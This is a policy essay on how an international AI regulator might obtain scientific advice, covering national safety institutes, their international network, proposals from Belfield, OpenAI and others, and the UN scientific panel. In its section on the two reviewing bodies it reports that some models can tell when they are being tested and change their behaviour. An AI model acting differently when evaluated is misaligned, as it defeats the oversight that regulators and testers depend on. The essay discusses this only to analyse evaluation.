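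Oliver Ritchie, who co-wrote the history of British AI policy, thinks companies' wariness is a reason to separate the two bodies, but not to do without a regulator. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie compares the institute to a fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and exits. Strict limits on what the institute could pass to the regulator would protect companies' confidence, as similar limits do in financial services. Ritchie also doubts that voluntary access will last. If the institute warns a company of a danger and the company goes ahead, the warning could later count against the company in a negligence claim, so companies may come to prefer not to know.

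A legal power to demand access would deal with part of this problem. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to hand over models for testing and set conditions for their release, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Testers would then depend less on companies' goodwill, although they would still want engineers to talk to them frankly, which is hard to compel. A company could also keep its model out of Britain. The Tony Blair Institute noted that most AI development happens elsewhere, so a British ban on a model would do little to make it safer for the rest of the world.

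Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the most detailed division of labour, which the committee proposed in a November 2026 report. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The institute would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements, with powers to pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a model's release, and suspend services already in use. The proposal keeps the close link between research and regulation that Blair and Hague wanted, but researchers would not make the final decisions.

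Burnham plans to seek an agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion, and Burnham is offering its expertise to other countries. This comes close to the research hub that Blair and Hague had in mind, but other governments remain free to ignore the institute's advice. Many have already set up their own institutes, including Japan, Germany, Brazil and China.

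## A network of national institutes as the adviser

An international regulator that relied on Britain alone for its science would depend on one government's budget and politics. With several institutes, the advice would continue if one country lost interest. The institutes could also check each other's results, as the IAEA's laboratories do when two of them analyse the same sample.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the most detailed plan for building a regulator on such a network in September 2024 and posted it the next year. Under the plan, an International AI Agency would develop safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. The agency would grow in five phases out of work that national institutes already have reasons to do together, rather than start with a treaty. Governments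 that regulate AI want to know that other countries are not undercutting them with weaker rules, and companies would rather report the same information once than in a dozen formats.

Critics of an IAEA for AI object that the major powers agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that tests can produce the evidence needed for agreement. Governments that disagree about AI in general can still examine how much a particular model helps someone trying to build a biological weapon. But the evidence will persuade only governments that accept each other's tests, so this approach depends largely on whether the institutes can agree on how to test.

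### From a shared test to a standard

In Belfield's first phase, the institutes would spend 2025 evaluating the next generation of models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The question was whether governments and companies would find the results useful. The British institute's work on GPT-5 suggests that they did. But companies can still refuse access, and their governments can block it. If only one institute can examine a model, the network gains little from having many members.

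In the second phase, the institutes would set up secure ways to share information, such as a collection of dangerous answers from models, or when a company plans to start training a model. They would also test models together and lend each other staff. Britain and the United States had already agreed to carry out at least one joint test and to explore staff exchanges.

Belfield expected the institutes to specialise as well. One might study how models work internally, while another measured how much they help people with dangerous biology. That would be more efficient than ten institutes each spending a little on every risk. But if only one institute understood biology, nobody else could tell when it was wrong. One remedy would be to have at least two institutes work on every important subject.

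This cooperation could produce international standards without a treaty. Belfield writes that if the institutes agree on the best practice for evaluations on a topic, and their countries' regulations adopt it, the result is a standard. Suppose one institute gives a model ten attempts at a hacking task and another gives it one. The model may then look dangerous in one country and harmless in the other. Once the institutes notice the difference, they could agree on the better method, and each country could write it into its own rules for companies.

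The institutes can agree on a method by themselves, but only legislators and regulators can make companies use it. The European Union could require this fairly easily, since its AI Act already places duties on the developers of the largest models. Britain has no frontier AI regulator to impose the method.

Belfield compares such a standard to IAEA safeguards, but the IAEA's largely optional safety standards are a closer match.

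### The International Network

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out plans to advance research, develop common practices for testing, find shared ways to interpret the results and help countries at every level of development to take part. It qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

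The members described the network as a forum for technical expertise. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model or a member to share a result, and its conclusions are not binding. Each institute also works within the mandate its government has given it.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members stayed the same. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the change reflected a renewed focus on the science of measuring and testing AI, and that Britain became the network's coordinator. In that role, Britain leads the drafting of shared guidance in 2026 but has no authority over the other members.

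The new name describes a narrower job than the old one. The founders had also wanted to suggest ways of reducing the risks from AI. A regulator would need both good measurements and advice on how to respond to them.

The network published its first points of agreement in early 2026. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and estimate how uncertain their results are. They should also consider different languages, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another. The American government announced the same work in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, a sign that it had not abandoned the network.

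The members left some harder questions open. One was whether a test should rest on a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. A regulator would need such a theory to interpret a high score. Another was how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, having just completed its first full guidance document. According to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is meant for independent organisations that test AI and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance, and keep records. In terms of Belfield's route to a standard, the institutes have begun to agree on methods, but the guidance itself is not binding.

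Three members published papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. France's institute considered how to test with limited time and money, and recommended first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This division of labour is modest, and still some way short of the specialisation Belfield had in mind, in areas such as biology or the inner workings of models. The French advice is also hard to follow internationally, because no international regulator yet makes decisions that a test could inform.

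### Summits, monitoring and inspections

In the third phase of Belfield's proposal, the institutes would handle technical questions and governments would settle policy at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments had said they would try to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Belfield thought these thresholds could develop into shared standards that, for instance, required companies to protect more capable models more strongly against theft. A permanent secretariat would follow up on promises between summits, since each host country had been providing its own staff.

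Governments have since met in Paris and New Delhi without agreeing on common thresholds. By the summer of 2026, discussion had spread across several rival forums. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff describe progress at a UN forum, company leaders now taking part in talks alongside governments, and Chinese plans for alternative institutions. The third phase was supposed to bring national rules together, and the split makes that harder even if the institutes continue to agree about testing.

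The fourth phase, monitoring, would begin with published documents. A monitor would check whether a company had released the safety policy it promised, and whether independent auditors found that the company was following it. If the company had promised to protect its most capable models strongly against theft, the monitor could ask whether that protection was in place. Later, the agency might monitor computing remotely, with cryptographic methods that would not reveal what a company was working on.

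No international agency does even the paper checks yet, but some American states have started to require the documents that a monitor would need. California makes developers disclose how they manage severe risks, New York has adopted a similar law, and Illinois has added independent checks of key disclosures, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Chris Lehane is head of global affairs at OpenAI, which wants Congress to turn these laws into a national one. An international monitor could compare such disclosures across countries, but for now each authority oversees only its own territory.

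In the fifth phase, inspectors would visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. This phase has not begun either, and Belfield did not expect it to come quickly. By Belfield's count, the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its inspection model. In the 1990s, American drug companies worried about their trade secrets lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons, and AI companies could easily make the same complaint.

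The first phase has largely happened and the second is well under way, but the third has stalled and the last two have not started internationally. The first two phases needed only technical staff and willing companies. From the third phase on, governments would have to accept limits on themselves. The main incentive Belfield proposes is access to the most advanced AI chips, which only countries that met the agency's standards could import.

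Belfield also considered whether China should join. A regulator that included every major AI power would make it harder for one of them to undercut the others. But Belfield thought an agency made up of American allies was more likely, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The International Network has no Chinese member.

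### The American member's mandate

The United States helped to found the network through its AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become CAISI. Under the mandate in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' AI systems, checks them for backdoors and tracks the state of international competition.

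An international regulator could use much of this expertise. But the same mandate requires CAISI to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and work to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". The IAEA's staff, by contrast, may not take instructions from any government.

CAISI's scientists could still give honest advice, but their employer has a declared interest in how strict an international regulator would be. A network reduces this problem because other institutes can disagree in public, though they would need access to the same American models to disagree convincingly.

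### OpenAI's American-led version

OpenAI's proposals for an international body have moved closer to a network of institutes since 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need to come under an international authority like the IAEA. It would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. Companies could first adopt some of these requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. The proposal gave no role to national safety bodies, as the British and American institutes did not yet exist.

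Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the comparison at the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said the world might need "something like an IAEA" and that it would have to respond rapidly as circumstances changed (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The IAEA itself gains new powers slowly, because states have to agree to them.

In May, just before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he suggested connecting CAISI with other countries' safety institutes as one way to establish it. This is close to Belfield's plan, except that Belfield doubted China would take part. It was unclear whether the White House would agree, since officials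 had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

The idea reached heads of government on 17 June, when AI executives joined them for lunch at the G7 summit in Evian, France. Altman now proposed an international forum, perhaps led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the financial crisis and which he once chaired. Lehane told reporters afterwards that the forum would be for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). That seems to exclude China, which Lehane had wanted to include a month earlier.

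Lehane also hoped that shared standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. This was a pressing concern at the lunch because the American government had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models the week before.

Altman set out the proposal in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. The forum would set standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks" and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Its members would be government representatives and independent technical experts. It would also act as a check on AI companies, which might otherwise take dangerous shortcuts as they compete, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries that signed up would get stable access to the most advanced models, according to *O plano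 de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026), from the Portuguese news site ECO.

Altman and Belfield both rely on an exchange like the one behind the IAEA, but Belfield would offer chips and Altman would offer models. Access to models would be a weak incentive for China, which develops strong models of its own.

The offer also makes impartial analysis harder to guarantee. If a country can lose access to American AI because of a finding that it has broken the rules, it will want to know who made the finding and whether the American government or an American company influenced it.

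### What OpenAI would have the institutes do

OpenAI's most detailed description of CAISI's role is in a plan for American law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which the company published on 2 June 2026, asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive salaries. CAISI would also need access to classified computers to run tests that draw on secret knowledge about weapons. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

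CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would gain a guaranteed chance to examine each of these models, but it would remain a scientific adviser. Its budget would be very important, because an understaffed CAISI might often miss the deadline.

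OpenAI also suggests that the network of CAISI and its foreign counterparts could help develop shared ways to measure how far AI has taken over the work of improving AI (recursive self-improvement). Over time, the network could build the methods and expertise that governments need to judge whether others are applying agreed safeguards. This resembles Belfield's fourth phase, except that OpenAI leaves the judgement to governments and does not propose an agency to make it.

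Lehane's article of 15 July connects the domestic plan to Altman's forum. Lehane calls for strengthening CAISI and for Congress to consider CAISI's place at the centre of federal testing. A national law would then be the foundation for a US-led international framework. Lehane quotes Altman's promise of expert and impartial analysis but does not say that CAISI or any other institute would supply it.

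OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, covers the international side in more detail. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants CAISI and national industry bodies to lead the work on standards, building on the safety institutes of ten other countries. The ten include Germany and India, which are not members of the International Network in their own right. The standards could cover how to measure the amount of research AI does inside a company, when a human must review it, and how to classify and report incidents.

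OpenAI said these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. The authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have restricted the deployment of a model anywhere in the world, while the institutes in its 2026 plans could only test, advise and write standards.

In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to argue for international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. The institutes might be able to assess whether that point had come, but someone else would have to order the halt, and OpenAI's plans for standards give no international body the power to do so.

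### Who would enforce the standards

*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, appeared on the same day as Altman's article and responded to what the executives had said at the G7. It argued that governments should accept the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should help companies write the standards, and countries should make the standards enforceable so that companies cannot ignore them. Brookings also wanted rules on how AI companies treat competitors and customers, a much wider subject than the safety of frontier models.

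Brookings took its examples from finance. International experts agreed on the Basel III rules, which set how much capital banks must hold, and national banking regulators enforced them. This model is promising for a network of institutes because it separates setting standards from enforcing them. But countries already had banking regulators with legal powers when they agreed on Basel III. Most members of the International Network have no equivalent for frontier AI, and would have to create one before the institutes' standards could be enforced in the same way.

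The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both America and China. The people who know most about testing AI models often have no power to regulate them, while the officials who have that power lack the knowledge. Linking the ten institutes would pool their expertise, but they would still lack the legal powers of a regulator.

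Another objection, made by the Brazilian government policy specialist James Görgen (2026) in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, is that the proposed institutions are "pre-designed by the regulated". He points out that the heads of three leading American AI companies all published plans for governing AI within five weeks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory third-party testing, with legal power to block a release, modelled on the American aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body that would receive models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Altman proposed the forum.

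OpenAI's blueprint gives some support to this worry. It would let a company release a model if CAISI misses its deadline, which protects the company when the government is slow. The national law that OpenAI wants would also override state laws on the same risks. The timing may have helped OpenAI as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the company offered a complete framework while Washington was still searching for one. Officials who are short of time and expertise may well start from OpenAI's draft.

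However, some of the companies' own proposals would constrain them. OpenAI's plan would require it to submit its best models for testing and publish the findings, and Amodei's would let the authorities stop a release. Companies also know things about their models that a good regulator would need to learn. Their involvement becomes a bigger problem if governments do not take over the work. OpenAI says in *AI policy window* that it will develop voluntary standards with other leading companies "with or without government support". If the institutes later adopt those standards for lack of anything better, the companies will have chosen the tests they have to pass.

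According to Tabassi and colleagues, participants at the summits of summer 2026 generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify such evaluators and large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. That would add people who can test models, which the institutes badly need. But an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep that company happy, so the institutes would still need enough staff and access to repeat some of the auditors' work.

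## An international agency with its own scientists

The International Network has ten members, compared with the UN's 193. Most countries have neither an institute that could test a frontier model nor an agreement with a company that would let them test one. If a regulator took all its science from the network, these countries would have to trust findings from a rival or a powerful ally, whereas an agency with its own scientists would answer to all of them.

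### Assurance for two countries

In July 2026 Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, made this case in PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. He wrote that the UN works on the demand side of AI, where people use the technology and feel its effects. It publishes ethical guidelines, holds summits and looks for ways AI can help with development. It has no meaningful presence on the supply side, where companies build, test and release frontier models. It has no technical staff who can examine a company's work, no arrangement for evaluating training runs and no shared system for reporting incidents across borders.

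Accascina asks why Britain and the United States should have the assurance of testing models before release when the other 191 countries do not. The count of two is a little low, because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the largest models on behalf of 27 states, and several other countries have institutes. But well over a hundred UN members still have to rely on what others tell them.

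They also have little say in what happens after the tests. In the summer of 2026 the American government took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later let about a hundred American institutions use it again. The technology affects people all over the world, Accascina notes, but the White House made both decisions. Other governments had no independent way to tell how much those decisions rested on evidence of danger and how much on American interests.

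Few of these governments could do the testing themselves. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Even governments with experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, so they rely largely on the developers' goodwill for assurance that a model is safe.

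Tests in London or Washington may also miss dangers that arise elsewhere. According to the panel, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A safeguard tested only against English-language bank fraud might well let it through.

Small countries have begun to ask for more control. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at a UN summit in Bridgetown in November 2026 that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that she agreed, when an interviewer asked, that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a switch to cut off the company's models in an emergency.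 To use such a switch well, Barbados would need advice that did not come only from the company or its home government.

Accascina cites the IAEA as proof that the world has solved this problem before. The agency's inspectors work inside nuclear plants, and countries with no nuclear industry benefit from checks they could not carry out themselves. Two rival powers dominated nuclear technology in 1953, much as two dominate AI today, and the agency was founded four years later.

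The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to an IAEA that would mostly inspect other countries, and the NPT later exempted them from its compulsory safeguards. An AI agency, however, would have to begin with the two leading AI powers, because most of the companies it would regulate are there.

### Two bodies that review the evidence

Two international scientific advisers on AI already exist, and both review research that others have done.

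The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened a public call for candidates the next month. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, he called the panel an "early warning system and evidence engine". In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members to three-year terms based on their expertise, with a balance of men and women and members from all five UN regional groups. Two members are from the United States, two are from China, and one each is from Russia, Iran and Israel.

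Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, as the IAEA's staff do. They elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat. Funding and other support come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

The panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research in an annual report that should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Assembly excluded military AI, and the panel takes this to include the military side of chemical and biological misuse. A regulator's adviser could hardly accept that limit, because one of the main things the British and American bodies test is whether AI systems can help with such weapons.

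The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page says the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

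An annual review cannot do much about that dilemma, because it depends on what others have measured and published. The panel's chart of rising test scores, for example, uses data from the research group Epoch AI. The panel's mandate does not entitle it to see unreleased models. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel published a brief in September on the risk of losing control of AI, and that Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, though they are free to decline.

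The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned it to cover the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio chairs this project too. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and had full discretion over its content.

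Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the panel that advises Bengio. The procedures in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* require the writers to acknowledge where experts disagree and why. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, make up the secretariat. A national safety body therefore already provides staff for an international scientific adviser, while independent experts decide what the report says.

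The International AI Safety Report (2026) summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. It reports that in 2025 several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was useful for governments to know a few months later, but a regulator deciding whether the next such model was safe to release would need the test results in time to act on them.

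The 2026 edition also found that some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A reviewer who has only the published score may not notice this, so someone has to examine how the model behaved during the test.

### Rigour and legitimacy

Government control of an agency's scientists may harm the science, but governments may ignore findings they had no part in producing. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to solve this problem while the UN was still designing its panel. AIGI is the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University's Oxford Martin School.

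The proposed body would have two layers. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the annual report. Above it, a council of 40 states elected by the General Assembly would approve the choice of experts and then the report. Four working groups would do the detailed work, and each could include up to three experts with industry ties, since companies know things about AI that nobody else does. The group on capabilities and risks would suggest thresholds for judging how dangerous a model is, drawing on the work of national safety institutes.

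Any state on the council could add a footnote saying it disagreed with the report. Changing the experts' wording and approving the whole report would each take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 states voted. Fourteen states could therefore protect the experts' wording, but they could also block the report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works by consensus, which Morse and colleagues thought unsuitable for a yearly report on a fast-moving subject.

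The UN gave its scientific panel more independence than this. No council of states votes on the panel's text, and the 40 experts publish what they broadly agree on. This protects the science, but it also means that no government has committed itself to the findings.

A vote by governments might do little harm in a general report on AI, but it would be much more dangerous as a regulator's way of deciding whether a particular model was safe. The developer's home country would have a strong reason to gather votes against an unwelcome finding, and many of the voting countries might depend on it for their AI. The IAEA's division of labour suits such cases better, because its staff make the finding and the governments on its Board decide how to respond.

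### Who would do the science?

Accascina proposes a small, permanent evaluation unit at the UN that would do more than review evidence. It could start with existing UN resources, such as the International Computing Centre. The unit would invite AI companies to extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American governments to cover it, and UN staff would do the science themselves. It could begin work without a treaty, but it could not require companies to give more access than they chose to.

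ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning each country's safety institute into a national regulator. Companies would need a licence from it to train any model using more than 10^25 FLOP. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut a model down. A separate Scientific Advisory Group would advise the Board on new capabilities and risks. Applicants would have to submit detailed safety plans, so the regulator would not have to rely on companies volunteering information.

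An international agency could copy this division between a board that decides and scientists who advise it. But it would need a treaty to get the powers that ControlAI's regulators would get from national parliaments. ControlAI's plan also does little for a country with no institute and no frontier companies to license.

Norway and Finland presented the idea of an international institution to world leaders on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, initially had 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to ensure that every region has access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". It also asks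 UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. Finnish president Alexander Stubb also prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to the same article.

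The call leaves open who would do the institution's science. This is a serious gap because, under the call's plan, someone must establish that a model has crossed a threshold before the institution can convene states. If only the developer and its home government can measure that, they effectively decide whether states meet. The institution would need scientists who could at least check the measurement, and preferably make it themselves.

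Four days before the call, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Their precedents differ on who does the science. The World Health Organization relies heavily on national laboratories to study new strains of flu. The OPCW has its own inspectors and laboratory, but national laboratories analyse many of the samples its inspectors collect.

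Guterres favoured an IAEA-style agency in June 2023, but by May 2024 he was asking for a scientific panel first, along with a UN AI office as a "light structure" for coordination, according to the Daily Tribune's *AI rules, safety, guardrails needed* (2024). He welcomed the Norwegian-Finnish call in September 2026 and urged states to explore the institution it described.

At a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, a few weeks before the end of his term, the UN Secretary-General asked states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year. Independent oversight would back the framework, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), and it would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of frontier models. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze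 controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said there that the framework should help each country develop its own ways of assessing and managing risk. That points more to national testers using common methods than to a central laboratory.

Creating an agency does not have to take decades. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* says that governments set up the International Energy Agency quickly after the 1970s oil shocks because they concentrated on what it had to do. However, that agency's founders were mostly Western allies who all needed oil. The United States and China are rivals in AI, and the American government has resisted global governance of it.

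### Borrowing staff, computers and secrets

The main objection to a scientific agency is that it would lack the staff, computing power and secret knowledge that testing requires. The UN panel, for example, has three people from the UN University helping to edit and draft its reports, far fewer than the British institute's technical staff. The specialists that a testing agency would need are also scarce.

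The agency could rely on national institutes to run most of its tests and have its own scientists judge the results. To find out whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, for example, the agency's scientists would choose the test and decide in advance what result would be worrying. Institutes in two countries would then run the test separately and send back their results with a full record of what the model did. The agency's scientists would compare the results, ask a third institute to repeat the test if they disagreed, and write the finding. The institutes would serve as designated laboratories, so the agency would need only enough scientists to direct their work and recognise an unreliable result. The IAEA's own laboratory in Austria helps it to do both.

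Member states could also lend scientists to the agency, as they do at the IAEA. While there, these scientists would have to take instructions only from the agency. That would be a real change for someone from CAISI, whose mandate includes representing American interests abroad.

The agency would not need a large data centre, because in many tests the model runs on the company's own machines and the tester only sends it questions or tasks. Long tests of AI agents cost more, but an institute could run those. Some newer methods examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, which requires much deeper access if the model is closed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that outsiders can use these methods independently only if companies give trusted evaluators such access.

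An international agency would struggle to run some tests itself, because they draw on classified knowledge about weapons that no government will give to an international staff. A national institute with the right clearance could run that part of the testing and report only the outcome, but the agency would have to take some of the result on trust. A second institute could check the result only if it had similar knowledge, and few do. The agency could also give an institute a model whose abilities the agency already knew and see whether the institute measured them correctly. This would expose incompetence more reliably than deliberate distortion, since an institute that recognised the model could take extra care with it.

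Borrowing does not solve the problem of access. An institute tests a company's models under its own agreement with that company, and it may not be free to share what it learns. The American government has already stopped foreign institutes from testing some American models, and it could do the same to a UN unit. Accascina expects companies to cooperate because an international evaluation would reassure customers outside Britain and the United States and spare companies separate arrangements with each country. That is plausible for a company that sells worldwide, but its home government may still refuse to allow the testing.

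Countries without frontier companies have some leverage as customers. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a recent declaration on AI safety, before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A large group of countries could set a similar condition and buy only models that the agency had been able to examine. A small country that tried this alone would probably lose access to the models.

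The agency could start with open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine internally without permission. Developers cannot recall these models, so a warning would come too late to stop their spread, but governments would know what to prepare for. The agency could also test the public versions of closed models in languages that national institutes tend to neglect. It would have partners for this, since a UN-supported network for building AI expertise has 27 centres across five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The agency's scientists would gain experience and a public record, which governments could examine before they had to rely on their judgement of an unreleased model.

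## Certifying states, or having no global regulator

An agency that needs to examine a company's AI models can do little if the company's home government refuses access. An international body could avoid this problem by checking whether each country regulates its AI industry properly, and leaving the country's own officials to inspect the companies.

Aviation already works this way, as *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it does not punish anyone. However, if the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have similar policies, so an airline that wants to fly to the biggest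 markets needs its government to meet the standards.

### The International AI Organisation

Trager and colleagues wanted states to create an International AI Organisation (IAIO) along the same lines. It would certify countries whose laws met international standards and whose regulators could enforce them. It would cover only civilian AI, because progress on military AI was likely to be slower.

The proposed standards might require a company to get a licence from its national regulator before developing a model using more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The company would have to describe its data and hardware in advance, and either it or an outside tester would evaluate the risks. Large data centres would need licences too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

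Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to get certified. Members could ban imports of products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and stop selling that country advanced chips. The IAIO could make such bans a condition of certification. Punishing another country normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to others. But if a government's own law already imposed the ban, the government would have to make an effort to avoid punishing the offender. If a major market left the system, though, other countries might follow.

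Under the IAIO, each country's officials would inspect its own companies, which would protect secrets better than an IAEA for AI. An inspector who examines a frontier model closely enough to judge its safety may also learn how to build one. The IAEA was easier to govern because the nuclear powers had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, are rivals, and each would suspect the other of using inspections to spy.

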